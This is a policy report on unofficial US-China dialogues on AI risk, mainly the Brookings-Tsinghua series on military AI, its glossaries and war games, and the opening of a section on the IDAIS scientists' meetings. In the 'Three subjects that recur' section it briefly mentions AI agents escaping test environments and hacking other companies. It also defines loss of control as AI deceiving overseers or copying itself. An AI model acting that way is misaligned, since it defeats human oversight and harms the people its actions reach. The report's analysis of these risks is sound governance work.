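# Unofficial US-China dialogues on AI risk since 2019

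## What Track II dialogues are and how their ideas can reach governments

Track II dialogues are unofficial meetings in which experts and former officials from different countries discuss problems their governments find hard to address directly. Think tanks and universities usually run them. They have accompanied official diplomacy for decades, covering subjects from nuclear disarmament to climate change. Since 2019, a growing number have brought Americans and Chinese together to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence, such as military accidents, terrorists using AI to make weapons, and AI systems escaping human control.

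The two governments have done less on AI risk through official channels. Their main steps have been a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, an agreement between the two presidents in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and a decision in September 2026 to set up an official dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (described in Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Some participants in the unofficial talks believe they helped bring about such outcomes. They may be right, but this is hard to check because most of the talks were deliberately private.

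### Who sits in the room

Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts and former officials who do not represent their governments. In Track I talks, which are official, delegates speak for their states and can commit them. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) borrows a broader scholarly definition of Track II that covers all informal, non-governmental contact between private citizens, which would include many academic conferences. In practice, the term usually refers to a planned meeting, often one of a series, held with policy in mind.

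Track 1.5 talks lie in between, as they are unofficial but some serving officials also attend. On August 25, 2026, the Asia Society, an American non-profit, and the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, which manages the Party's foreign relations, held the third round of a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing that they had started in 2023. Feng (2026) reported in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that about 40 people attended and discussed political trust, trade and cooperation on AI.

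The serving officials Feng mentions all came from Chinese government departments and local governments, while the Americans came from "strategic and business circles" and included John L. Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees. Judging by this list, the format gave private Americans access to Chinese officials but gave the Chinese side no access to serving American officials. The Americans had also met the day before with Wang Huning, whom Feng calls China's top political advisor. Such access is a large part of what Track 1.5 dialogues offer.

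### The working rules

Organisers usually keep the discussion off the record, so that nobody outside learns who said what. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology who joined several AI dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, said in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that this lets people speak more candidly about sensitive matters and feel no need to reach a public consensus. Some groups still publish what they agree on. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing and lists the members of both delegations.

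Participants who speak candidly may give away too much. Guest and Williams worry that a dialogue could help a rival build more dangerous AI, or could reveal how capable a country's systems are against its government's wishes. Discussing safety techniques can also be risky, because a technique that makes a model easier to steer makes it less likely to misbehave but also more useful, including to an army. Guest and Williams advise favouring topics such as regulation, risk assessment before a model's release, and red lines, meaning capabilities or uses of AI that the parties say nobody should develop or allow.

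Participants in Track II meetings cannot negotiate on behalf of their governments. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that "we are not the government." Because the participants cannot bind anyone, governments keep what Edelman calls "total deniability" and can take up all or part of an idea from the talks, or ignore it.

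Track II dialogues let officials test an idea without formally proposing it. Suppose the White House would accept a certain compromise but doesn't know whether Beijing would. If an American diplomat proposes it and Beijing refuses, the United States has revealed what it would accept and gained nothing. If a retired official instead raises it as a personal thought, the Chinese participants can report it at home and return with a reaction, and neither government has changed its official position. This deniability also makes the history of these talks hard to write, because governments can deny sending an idea and decline to say that they received one.

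Private foundations provide much of the money on the American side. According to Yaqi Li's prize essay for China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation fund the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. Li argues that independence from government budgets helped the AI exchanges survive a political freeze, whereas climate cooperation relied on leaders' sponsorship and shrank when they withdrew it. The drawback, Li says, is distance from power, because the foundations that pay for Track II support one professional circle, defence-minded donors support another at the think tanks that shape US strategy, and the two seldom mix. Private money doesn't make the talks fully independent of politics either. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in an economic dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies,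 a Washington think tank, told NPR that they need some government support on both sides to work.

Organisers often choose a third country, where neither side is the host. American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in May 2024, the week after the official talks in Geneva, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) took another group to Vienna in December 2025. The chair's summary, GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026), describes sessions on how the two countries might work together on AI and nuclear energy. But many rounds take place in Beijing or Shanghai.

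### Why the Chinese side stands closer to its state

The institutions that send Chinese participants have less room to criticise their government than former American officials at think tanks, who often criticise the administration. In February 2025, Chinese researchers launched a national AI safety network, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Its members included the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Fu Ying, one of the best-known Chinese voices on AI risk abroad, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

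A proposal that persuades a Chinese participant has a more direct route to officials than one that persuades an American professor. But American participants have trouble telling whether their Chinese counterparts are giving personal opinions or instructed ones, and Li notes that this doubt affects which joint projects Western researchers will take on. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says that the views of the experts it surveys are not government policy but help shape the debate inside China. The difference between Chinese and American participants is one of degree, since DefenseScoop describes the experts from both countries who met in Thailand as having close government ties.

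### How an idea travels

Participants can tell officials what they heard. Edelman argues that this helps because people in government lack the time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies and count on outsiders to do that work. On the Chinese side, Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University, told Feng that Track 1.5 meetings carry assessments and "feasible proposals" to the departments that make decisions. Briefings are probably the most common route, but they also leave the fewest traces. Li's essay treats regular briefings in Washington as something that still needs to be set up.

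Ideas can also reach governments when people move between the dialogues and government jobs. Edelman and Ryan Hass, his colleague in the Brookings talks, both served in the US government before they joined the talks. Moves in the other direction matter more for policy, because participants who enter government can act on what they learned. Li's main example is from Britain, where Jade Leung went from an Oxford research centre to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the UK's AI safety institute. Her career shows how the mechanism works, but it is not evidence that it has worked between the US and China.

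A published text can reach officials who never met its authors. The Brookings and Tsinghua groups have issued a glossary of AI terms with parallel American and Chinese definitions, and a group of leading computer scientists has issued joint statements on red lines. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, credits Track II statements with having "informed" later official negotiations. Such influence is hard to establish. Li, who admires the glossary, complains that no mechanism feeds its definitions into the work of the US standards agency. Because published texts have a date and exact wording, anyone can compare them with later official documents.

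In the remaining case, the idea starts inside a government. Officials give a proposal to participants in a Track II dialogue, see how the other side reacts, and then decide whether to raise it formally. The clearest account of this in US-China relations is not about AI.

### An example: the return of military talks, 2022 to 2024

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing regards as its territory. China responded by suspending military, law enforcement and climate talks with the United States. The danger of this became clear in early 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, tried to reach his counterpart on the two militaries' crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, recounts the episode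 in a September 2026 essay as a warning about hotlines in general.

Sarah Beran was the top China official on the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. She told NPR in September 2026 that she and her colleagues had "floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about what a resumption might look like, specifically at what level officers would talk and on what topics. She said they then returned to official channels to negotiate.

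The official talks are well documented. Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023 and agreed to resume military communication, including the annual defence policy talks and the meetings on safety at sea and in the air (Breaking Defense, 2024). The two countries' top generals spoke by video on December 21, and defence officials met at the Pentagon on January 8 and 9, 2024. *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (Kuramitsu, 2024) identifies the Pentagon talks as the first formal in-person meeting between the two militaries in four years. The air and sea safety meeting followed in April, with about 18 officials from each side, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-China military talks on air and maritime safety resume* (2024).

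Beran's account is much better evidence of Track II's influence than a participant's hope that someone was listening, because she was in a position to know and describes something her own office did. But her account is brief and came three years later, when she was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an organisation that runs Track II dialogues. She does not name a specific dialogue, give a date or mention a Chinese reply.

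Her emphasis was different when she briefed reporters just after the summit. According to Breaking Defense's *Still ways to go before mil-to-mil talks with China restart* (2023), she said that the restart had needed "a signal from the very top", and that policy experts, theatre commanders and operators would all take part once talks resumed. The article doesn't mention Track II, but this proves little, since a serving official has good reason not to disclose a back channel.

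The resumption of the military talks can also be explained fairly completely without the unofficial ones. Austin had been publicly pressing for the channels to reopen. American and Chinese officials were already meeting again on other subjects, and had discussed nuclear arms control in Washington on November 6. Both presidents wanted something to announce. The talks that resumed also had established formats, so no think tank had to design them. Most likely, Track II showed the White House early which arrangement Beijing would accept, and perhaps saved some time. Beran's account supports that, but it doesn't show that the military talks would have stayed suspended without Track II.

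### The AI dialogues since 2019

Kimmel cites a count of 12 Track II dialogues on AI safety between China and the West from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that studies AI safety in China. Kimmel gives no list, criteria or date for the count. In spring 2024, Concordia had counted eight AI-focused dialogues since 2022, including Track 1.5 dialogues, and only two concentrated on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. "The West" also includes more than the United States. For example, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy held four rounds with Europeans in 2024 and 2025, summarised in its *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Twelve is best treated as a rough estimate of the field's size, and the number of strictly US-China series may well be lower.

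The longest-running series focused on AI is the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, which began in October 2019. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the non-profit Safe AI Forum convenes for senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, followed in October 2023 and had met five times by early 2026. Economic dialogues also discuss AI, through trade and chips. One such series, the National Committee's talks on the digital economy, held in partnership with the China-U.S. Green Fund, had its eighth round in October 2025. Other series cover military AI, and since 2024 a few have covered biology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) names a forum of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and a series by the organisation INHR as the first talks between Chinese and Western experts on how AI might affect biosecurity, including by helping someone make a biological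 weapon.

### Three subjects that recur

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily correct or stop it. A system might copy itself onto other computers or deceive the people who oversee it. Kimmel points to recent cases in which AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. These cases do not meet the definition if people could still shut the agents down, but they have made the worry less abstract. Chinese experts disagree about how urgent this risk is. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, warned that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that another state-affiliated think tank accepts that the risk exists but gives it medium-to-low priority because it looks unlikely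 in the near term.

Military AI raises a different fear, that of an unintended war. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's security centre, has warned that one side could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The stakes are highest in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. Experts on this risk mostly look for confidence-building measures, which are limited steps, such as notification or an agreed definition, that make rivals less likely to misread each other without limiting their forces. According to China-US Focus, experts in past exchanges have clarified terminology, worked through case studies and run simulations. It describes the simulations as especially valuable.

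Export controls are US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Most Americans in these talks see them as a matter of trade and security policy, and Kimmel would leave them to the economic channels that already handle them. Many Chinese participants don't accept this separation. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs article whose writer has joined some Track II exchanges, reports that the Chinese side raised chip restrictions as part of "AI safety", along with content rules and copyright. The underlying objection is that a country that denies another the hardware for AI is not obviously a partner in making AI safe. Beran told NPR that fear of chokepoints on both sides is one reason AI is among the hardest subjects to discuss.

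### Four questions about influence

Anyone who credits a Track II dialogue with an official outcome has to answer four questions.

1. **Was the idea on record in a dialogue first?** The best evidence is a dated text, older than the official one and close to it in substance. Broad phrases don't count for much. China's premier, Li Qiang, called human control over AI a red line at Davos in January 2024, so a later document that mentions human control need not owe anything to a dialogue.

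2. **Is there a route by which it travelled?** This could be a briefing, a person who sat in both rooms, or an official paper that cites the unofficial one. Two similar texts with nothing to connect them may only mean that two groups of sensible people looked at the same problem.

3. **Does an official confirm it?** Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who took part in talks on military AI, told NPR that years of quiet Track II dialogue made the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons possible. That is a participant's judgement. A statement from someone who worked on the decision inside government, as Beran did on the military talks, is worth a good deal more, though former officials also have reputations and employers.

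4. **What else could explain the outcome?** Leaders like to have something to announce at summits, and both governments can see for themselves that an accidental nuclear war would be bad. The more obvious the common interest, the less a dialogue needs to have contributed, and the more it matters whether the official text contains some odd or specific detail that the participants had worked out beforehand.

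## The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security

The longest-running AI dialogue between Americans and Chinese grew out of a fear of arms races. By 2018, DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, and people in Washington and Beijing were talking about a race for military AI. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, explained the reasoning in *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public Brookings webinar. He worried that two powers building up military AI without talking would misread each other and could end up in a war neither wanted. He also thought a two-country channel was the right place to begin because, in his reading, the norms against nuclear proliferation had started between the superpowers and spread from there.

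In July 2019 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on AI at the World Peace Forum, a security conference in Beijing. Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, recalled at a webinar that Brookings then proposed a dialogue on AI and national security to Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS. The two institutions held the first round that October. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) names Fu and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, as the project's initiators. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, traces it to an earlier conversation he had with a senior leader, whom he did not name.

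### Who takes part

By January 2025 Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, was leading the American team. Ryan Hass, who runs Brookings' China center, had worked on China at the National Security Council and helped run Xi Jinping's state visit in 2015. R. David Edelman had advised the Obama White House on technology and says in the Brookings podcast that he spent years in a UN group of governmental experts on cybersecurity. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, designs the team's war games.

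Xiao is the most visible member of the Chinese team. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), an interim report on the first nine rounds, lists 17 members. They include two retired senior colonels and an institute director from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, and CISS says a few others "prefer not to be identified." The group that wrote the Chinese definitions of AI terms also included two professors from the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. Brookings credits its definitions to "the U.S. experts" without naming them, so outsiders can't fully compare the two teams.

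Xiao and Zhu write that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. If serving officials sat in on a round, even silently, that round was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II. Xiao and Zhu don't say which country's officials came or how often, and Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, also published in April 2024, doesn't mention observers. The summary reports matter more for tracing influence, because if both teams sent them regularly, each government had a written account of what the other country's experts were willing to say. But the reports are not public, and nobody has shown that a particular official read one.

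### How it lasted

The pandemic closed borders within months of the first round, and the teams moved online. Meserole thought they were fortunate to have already met in person and gotten to know one another. When they could travel again, they met in third countries, often in Munich around the time of its annual security conference. The ninth round took place there on February 18, 2024, and the twelfth in February 2025. By June 2026, CISS counted 14 rounds, roughly one every six months.

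The dialogue kept up that pace through the suspension of military talks in 2022 and the balloon crisis of 2023, but progress was uneven. Xiao and Zhu say the discussions advanced "haltingly", and Xiao told the webinar audience that each new set of sanctions made them harder. Hass remembers meetings that seemed to achieve nothing, followed by sudden progress.

Meserole gives much of the credit to the teams' working methods. They agreed at the start to keep quiet about the project, which removed the pressure to perform for an audience at home. They also left time for dinners and private conversations. Xiao puts more weight on motive. She says both teams thought the subject was too important to drop and believed think tanks should do the preparatory work while the governments were not ready to talk.

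Edelman says the dialogue happens "in a context not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest." Neither government has to believe the other's assurances to see that a war started by faulty software would be a disaster for both. This plausibly explains why nobody stopped the talks. It explains less about what they could achieve, since meeting requires less of a government than accepting limits on its own weapons.

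The Chinese participants have tended to give trust a larger role. Xiao listed it among the dialogue's original aims and judged that the experts had built it among themselves. In Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a set of essays by members of both teams written after July 2025, she called rebuilding basic trust between the countries "the only viable path forward." In the same collection, Kahl looked for measures worth taking even between suspicious rivals. If trust must come first, very little can happen until relations improve. By September 2026 Xiao had moved some way towards the American position. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) proposed practical steps alongside continued rivalry, though she still thought official talks would need a minimum of mutual confidence.

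### Early work on weapons

In the first rounds, each team wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. He argued that an army has a reason to cut corners on safety if it thinks its rival doesn't understand the dangers, because it expects the rival to rush ahead. Memos showing that Chinese and American experts knew the same failure modes weakened that reason in both countries. Meserole believes this helped participants argue against fielding military AI before it was ready, though the evidence is his own recollection.

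The teams then looked for limits on AI-enabled weapons. Xiao and Zhu name four topics from this stage: target identification, compliance with international law, training data and the security of the systems. Target identification depends on training data, because a weapon that uses machine learning recognises targets by patterns in its training examples. If the examples contain too few ambulances, the weapon may mistake one for a troop carrier, even if its owner has sincerely promised never to attack ambulances. A rule about targets therefore also requires some rule about data and testing.

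Brookings says the teams wanted to find out whether they could agree on "common boundaries around acceptable uses of AI in national security." They found it easier to agree on general principles than on specific prohibitions. Both accepted that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war, in particular distinction (attack only military targets) and proportionality (do not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain). Those rules bind both militaries whether or not a weapon contains AI, so restating them required little concession from either side. A list of forbidden targets or uses would have been a larger step. Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, was still recommending one in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, where he asked the major powers to agree on military uses of AI that are "strictly off limits," which suggests the experts had not already settled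 the matter.

### War games without flags

The experts had few public cases of AI in combat to study, so the teams wrote hypothetical ones. Schneider says they began with simple written scenarios, which moved participants away from their prepared positions. She was surprised that they could discuss AI and nuclear weapons in the first set. Other scenarios covered the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon and AI-generated disinformation. Xiao and Zhu add autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large language models that advise commanders in battle.

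The two sides took turns writing the scenarios. Schneider could see from their choices which dangers each side took most seriously. When they could meet in person, they moved on to games in which mixed teams of Americans and Chinese tried to contain a crisis set off by an AI error. Schneider wrote the cases so that players couldn't tell which country had suffered the accident.

Lu Chuanying, who played on the Chinese side, concluded that AI gives commanders better information faster but also adds uncertainty that can lead to escalation. He recalled that almost everyone kept insisting on a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve the system's action.

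The design made cooperation easier, but it also limits what can be learned from the results. In a real crisis, everybody knows whose drone it was. Officials would be asking whether the other side had acted on purpose, and they would not be on the same team as the people they suspected. Agreement under Schneider's rules shows that the experts share a dislike of accidental war, and perhaps that they recognise the same ways it could start, but not that their governments would interpret the same accident in the same way. Schneider describes her account as fairly optimistic and says that the games also exposed disagreements and misperceptions.

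CISS reported in 2024 that the teams had agreed to set up a working group on scenarios, which would look for risk factors and emergency procedures and publish its findings.

### Accident or attack

An unmanned boat could ram a foreign warship because the boat's software misread a sensor. The warship's government would be unable to see the software, and would have perhaps minutes to decide whether the collision was a malfunction or the start of an attack.

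In the *Steps* collection, Melanie Sisson, of the American team, divides an AI-powered military crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. The crisis can start with a technical failure, such as an ordinary error in the model, an error nobody can identify, or a distorted signal. It can also start with a government's use of the system, whether deliberate, accidental or unauthorised. The other country sees only the action and its effect, and has to guess at the cause. If its response also relies on AI, that second system can fail too. A writer in China-US Focus argues that the speed of AI-enabled decisions and joint strikes makes a confrontation more intense and escalation more likely.

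Sisson wants to help governments decide which of these causes to tackle first. The usual method is to multiply the probability of each failure by the harm it would do, but she concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. She suggests instead counting the foreseeable scenarios for each type of system, or starting with the systems closest to deployment. Sun prefers a combined approach, dealing with mature systems first while monitoring newer ones, because an immature technology can arrive suddenly. None of them claims that this yields a firm ranking.

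Kahl is more interested in what the two governments could do now. He suggests that they:

- agree on a classification of AI failures and incidents;
- notify each other of peacetime exercises with AI-enabled systems such as drone swarms;
- settle in advance how to communicate when a system does something unintended;
- require a human to authorise any use of weapons when their ships or aircraft meet in peacetime;
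- promise not to fake each other's official communications with AI, and adopt ways to verify voice and text.

The last proposal addresses a practical problem, since a call explaining that a drone has malfunctioned is useless if the person who answers suspects a deepfake.

Kahl also explains why verification will be hard. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell a drone that runs AI software from one that doesn't, and the same software may run on civilian networks. To prove that a system is safe, its owner might have to reveal enough for the other side to defeat it. Sun adds that in many systems the human merely approves what the machine has proposed and has little real chance to intervene. Keeping a pledge of human authorisation would then do little to prevent an accident.

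A government that had attacked on purpose would also have a strong incentive to call the attack a malfunction. Sun wants crisis channels to include technical means of distinguishing attacks from malfunctions, and proposes that militaries keep detailed logs of AI errors. Logs would help a government understand its own accident, but to convince a rival during a crisis, it would have to share some of them, which brings back the problem of secrecy. Measures taken before a crisis, such as notification and agreed categories, look more achievable.

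### Two glossaries

Early on, the participants realised that they were using the same words for different things. In *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* (February 2024), Sun and Liu suggested that the two governments should likewise begin their own talks with AI terminology, among other subjects. Xiao says the teams were encouraged that the five recognised nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

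The Brookings and CISS teams produced two separate sets of definitions rather than a joint glossary. The Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42. CISS reported "joint interpretation" of 25 of them, and Xiao and Zhu go further, describing consensus on 25 terms. The American set is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), published on August 30, 2024 and extended in March 2025 and January 2026. The Chinese experts published three reports, beginning with CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). For the second, CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the teams exchanged 20 risk-related terms at the twelfth round in Munich and each defined nine. The third covers loss of control.

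Dong Ting, a member of the terminology group, told the webinar audience that the exercise was not only about agreeing on definitions but also "about understanding why we define things differently," according to China Daily.

The American definition of autonomous weapons, which comes from a Pentagon directive, covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention after activation. It explicitly includes weapons that a human supervises and can override. The Chinese experts repeat their government's distinction between acceptable and unacceptable autonomous weapons. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics: it is lethal, it operates without any human control throughout its mission, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways humans cannot predict.

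The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable. A drone that chooses its own targets is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it is not an unacceptable one under the Chinese definition if an operator can recall it. A ban on unacceptable weapons would therefore allow such a drone, along with most weapons that either army is likely to want, since few commanders would ask for one they can't switch off. If a Chinese official said after an incident that no unacceptable autonomous weapon had been involved, the Americans would still not know whether a human had chosen the target.

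The Chinese position looks stricter on "meaningful human control." The Chinese experts note that this is not an official military term in China, and take it to mean that humans confirm the critical steps, such as verifying the target and approving the strike. The American definition requires that operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and have proper training and a properly tested weapon. An operator who knowingly launches a well-tested weapon into an area where it will pick its own target might meet the American definition but would not meet the Chinese one. Neither glossary is stricter on every term, so a negotiator who compared only one pair of definitions could misjudge the other side's position.

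The Americans define **loss of control** as a situation in which humans can't direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them, improves itself or copies itself. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) defines it as either a system failing to operate in line with human-intended objectives or humans being unable to exercise effective oversight and intervention. The second part is close to the American meaning, but the first is much broader, because a system can fail to meet its intended objectives while people can still turn it off.

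If a Chinese naval drone strayed off course but still answered commands, a Chinese officer could correctly report a loss of control under the Chinese definition. An American who received the message might conclude that nobody could stop the drone, and prepare to shoot it down. Conversely, if the two governments agreed to report every loss of control, the Americans might not report a malfunction that they had quickly contained, and Beijing might later regard the silence as concealment. The two sides would need to agree on what the term covers before relying on any channel for reporting AI incidents.

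The Chinese entry extends the term further, to terrorists obtaining knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons from a model. Most Americans would call that misuse, since the model may be doing what its user asked. The author, a professor of military law, also suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide when a state controls an armed group. Under the stricter test, a state controls an act only if it directly ordered it. He offers the tests as an analogy and doesn't say what they would imply for responsibility, but a government might be tempted to argue that it never ordered what its malfunctioning weapon did.

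The definitions don't bind anyone, and Brookings states that official policy supersedes its glossary. But both teams drew heavily on government documents, and the Chinese team also used its military's dictionary, so each glossary is a reasonable guide to how officials on that side use the words. The glossaries are probably the most useful thing the dialogue has published. Schneider said in January 2025 that the Americans were still waiting for China to publish policies on military AI like those the Pentagon already had, and when a journalist asked the panel how the two militaries' approaches compared, nobody answered at first.

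### From weapons to cyberattack and disease

The first terms the teams compared concerned weapons and their control, while those of 2025 concerned risk. The American additions include "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk," which Brookings defines as risks of permanent harm to at least 20 percent of a nation's or the world's population. Brookings added one term in January 2026, almost certainly "loss of control," since CISS posted its report on that subject the same day.

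The experts had different expectations of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities in general. At the January 2025 webinar, Hass said the Chinese had been more sceptical about it. Lu said the current technical path would not lead to AGI. Dong said the Chinese preferred practical applications, partly because Chinese startups must show investors a return sooner. Xiao objected to treating scepticism as a national view, since Chinese scientists argue fiercely about AGI among themselves. By December 2025, the Chinese glossary was quoting a Chinese safety framework on the possibility that AI could seek power and compete with humanity for control, which people can think worth preparing for even if they don't expect AGI soon.

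The dialogue then turned to misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, which CISS's 2024 report had listed as a concern. It was a main topic when the teams met in Munich in February 2026, and the discussion led to two publications. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan of the American team points out that someone refused help by one country's models can try the other country's. He proposes common rules on cyber, chemical and biological requests to prevent this "safety arbitrage." He also proposes that the two countries share information about people who have tried to misuse models, and that they set up an emergency line in case an attacker makes a cyberattack on one country appear to come from the other.

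Michael O'Hanlon, also of the American team, is less confident. Any agreement would be hard to verify because biological laboratories and computers don't have the large, distinctive footprint of a missile base, and he doubts that great powers will police terrorists together while they deploy the same technologies against each other. Qi Haotian, of the Chinese team, thinks cooperation is feasible if it starts with specific cases and small steps, such as both countries adopting similar safeguards on biological questions in parallel. He adds that the safeguards must not keep poorer countries from developing AI, a condition that none of the Americans raised in those essays.

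The Chinese team published its own collection, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (on the misuse of AI by non-state actors and its effects on international security), in March 2026 (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). In it, Xiao argues that the danger comes less from new weapons than from models that condense years of expertise for untrained users. She cites a RAND study in which three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on reconstructing a live virus. She proposes deciding what to release based on what a model can do, instead of arguing about open and closed models in general. This issue matters directly to China because its companies are prominent makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

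Sun goes further in the same collection, recommending that multilateral export controls cover highly capable models and key equipment. He says that existing controls mostly serve technological competition but also help somewhat to keep such models from unidentified users. This argument, which is missing from official statements, is unexpected from a Chinese scholar at a time when Beijing was denouncing American chip restrictions.

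By June 2026, weapons had become one subject among several. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains five essays on AI safety, wider cooperation, AGI, military uses and disinformation. Sun advised the two governments to build on the principles they already shared in military matters and not to rush into substantive military talks.

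Technology explains much of this change, since nobody in 2019 was using a chatbot to look for flaws in a power company's software. But the newer subjects are also politically easier. Terrorists are a common enemy, and the two sides can discuss them without either army disclosing anything about its weapons. Xiao and Zhu predicted in April 2024 that general AI governance would be easier to put on an official agenda than military AI. A wider agenda may therefore mean that the dialogue has made progress, or that it has moved away from the problem it began with. There is some evidence against the second interpretation. In September 2026 Xiao proposed that the two governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. The proposal takes up the earlier question of which targets should be off limits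 and applies it to power grids and hospitals.

### Who speaks in each text

The two teams have published a good deal but have not jointly signed any of the main texts below. Some of these texts include contributions from both delegations, in which the participants give their own views.

| Date | Text | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Statement of progress and areas of agreement (Brookings) | American side |
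| April 2024 | Interim report on nine rounds (CISS) | Chinese side |
| August 2024 to January 2026 | Glossary, with two additions (Brookings) | American side |
| 2024 to January 2026 | Three terminology reports (CISS) | Chinese side |
| January 2025 | Public webinar (Brookings) | Members of both teams, individually |
| After July 2025 | Essays on military crises (Brookings) | Members of both teams, individually |
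| Early 2026 | Essays on non-state actors (Brookings) | Members of both teams, individually |
| March 2026 | Essays on non-state actors, in Chinese (Lu and colleagues) | Chinese side |
| June 2026 | Essays on AI in the two countries (Xiao and colleagues) | Chinese side |

The April 2024 texts from Brookings and CISS cover the same nine rounds but report different points of agreement. Brookings lists shared understandings on the laws of war, human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, and human control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The CISS text, which does not mention nuclear weapons, lists shared worries about unpredictable systems, biased algorithms, and misuse by hackers and terrorists, then describes the working groups.

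The April text is an American account of what Chinese experts accepted, but this doesn't mean that Brookings invented the agreement. CISS may have thought the subject too sensitive to publish, or less interesting than the terminology. When Kahl repeated the claim at the webinar nine months later, the Chinese panellists did not dispute it, though by then the two presidents had endorsed the same principle.

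## The scientists' dialogues on loss of control

The Brookings-Tsinghua talks took up loss of control only after years of work on weapons, but it was the reason for holding the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS brings together senior computer scientists from China and the West, along with some governance experts and former officials, to discuss how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The group has met at Ditchley Park near Oxford (October 2023) and in Beijing (March 2024), Venice (September 2024), Shanghai (July 2025) and London (April 2026).

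Each meeting has produced a statement in English and Chinese, which participants sign by name. Unlike the separate reports from Brookings and Tsinghua, these statements show directly what both sides accepted, though it is harder to tell how much the signatures matter.

### Who convenes, pays and signs

Four scientists called the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua and a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the announcement from Russell's research centre, CHAI, lists the other partners as FAR AI, a safety non-profit, and the Ditchley Foundation.

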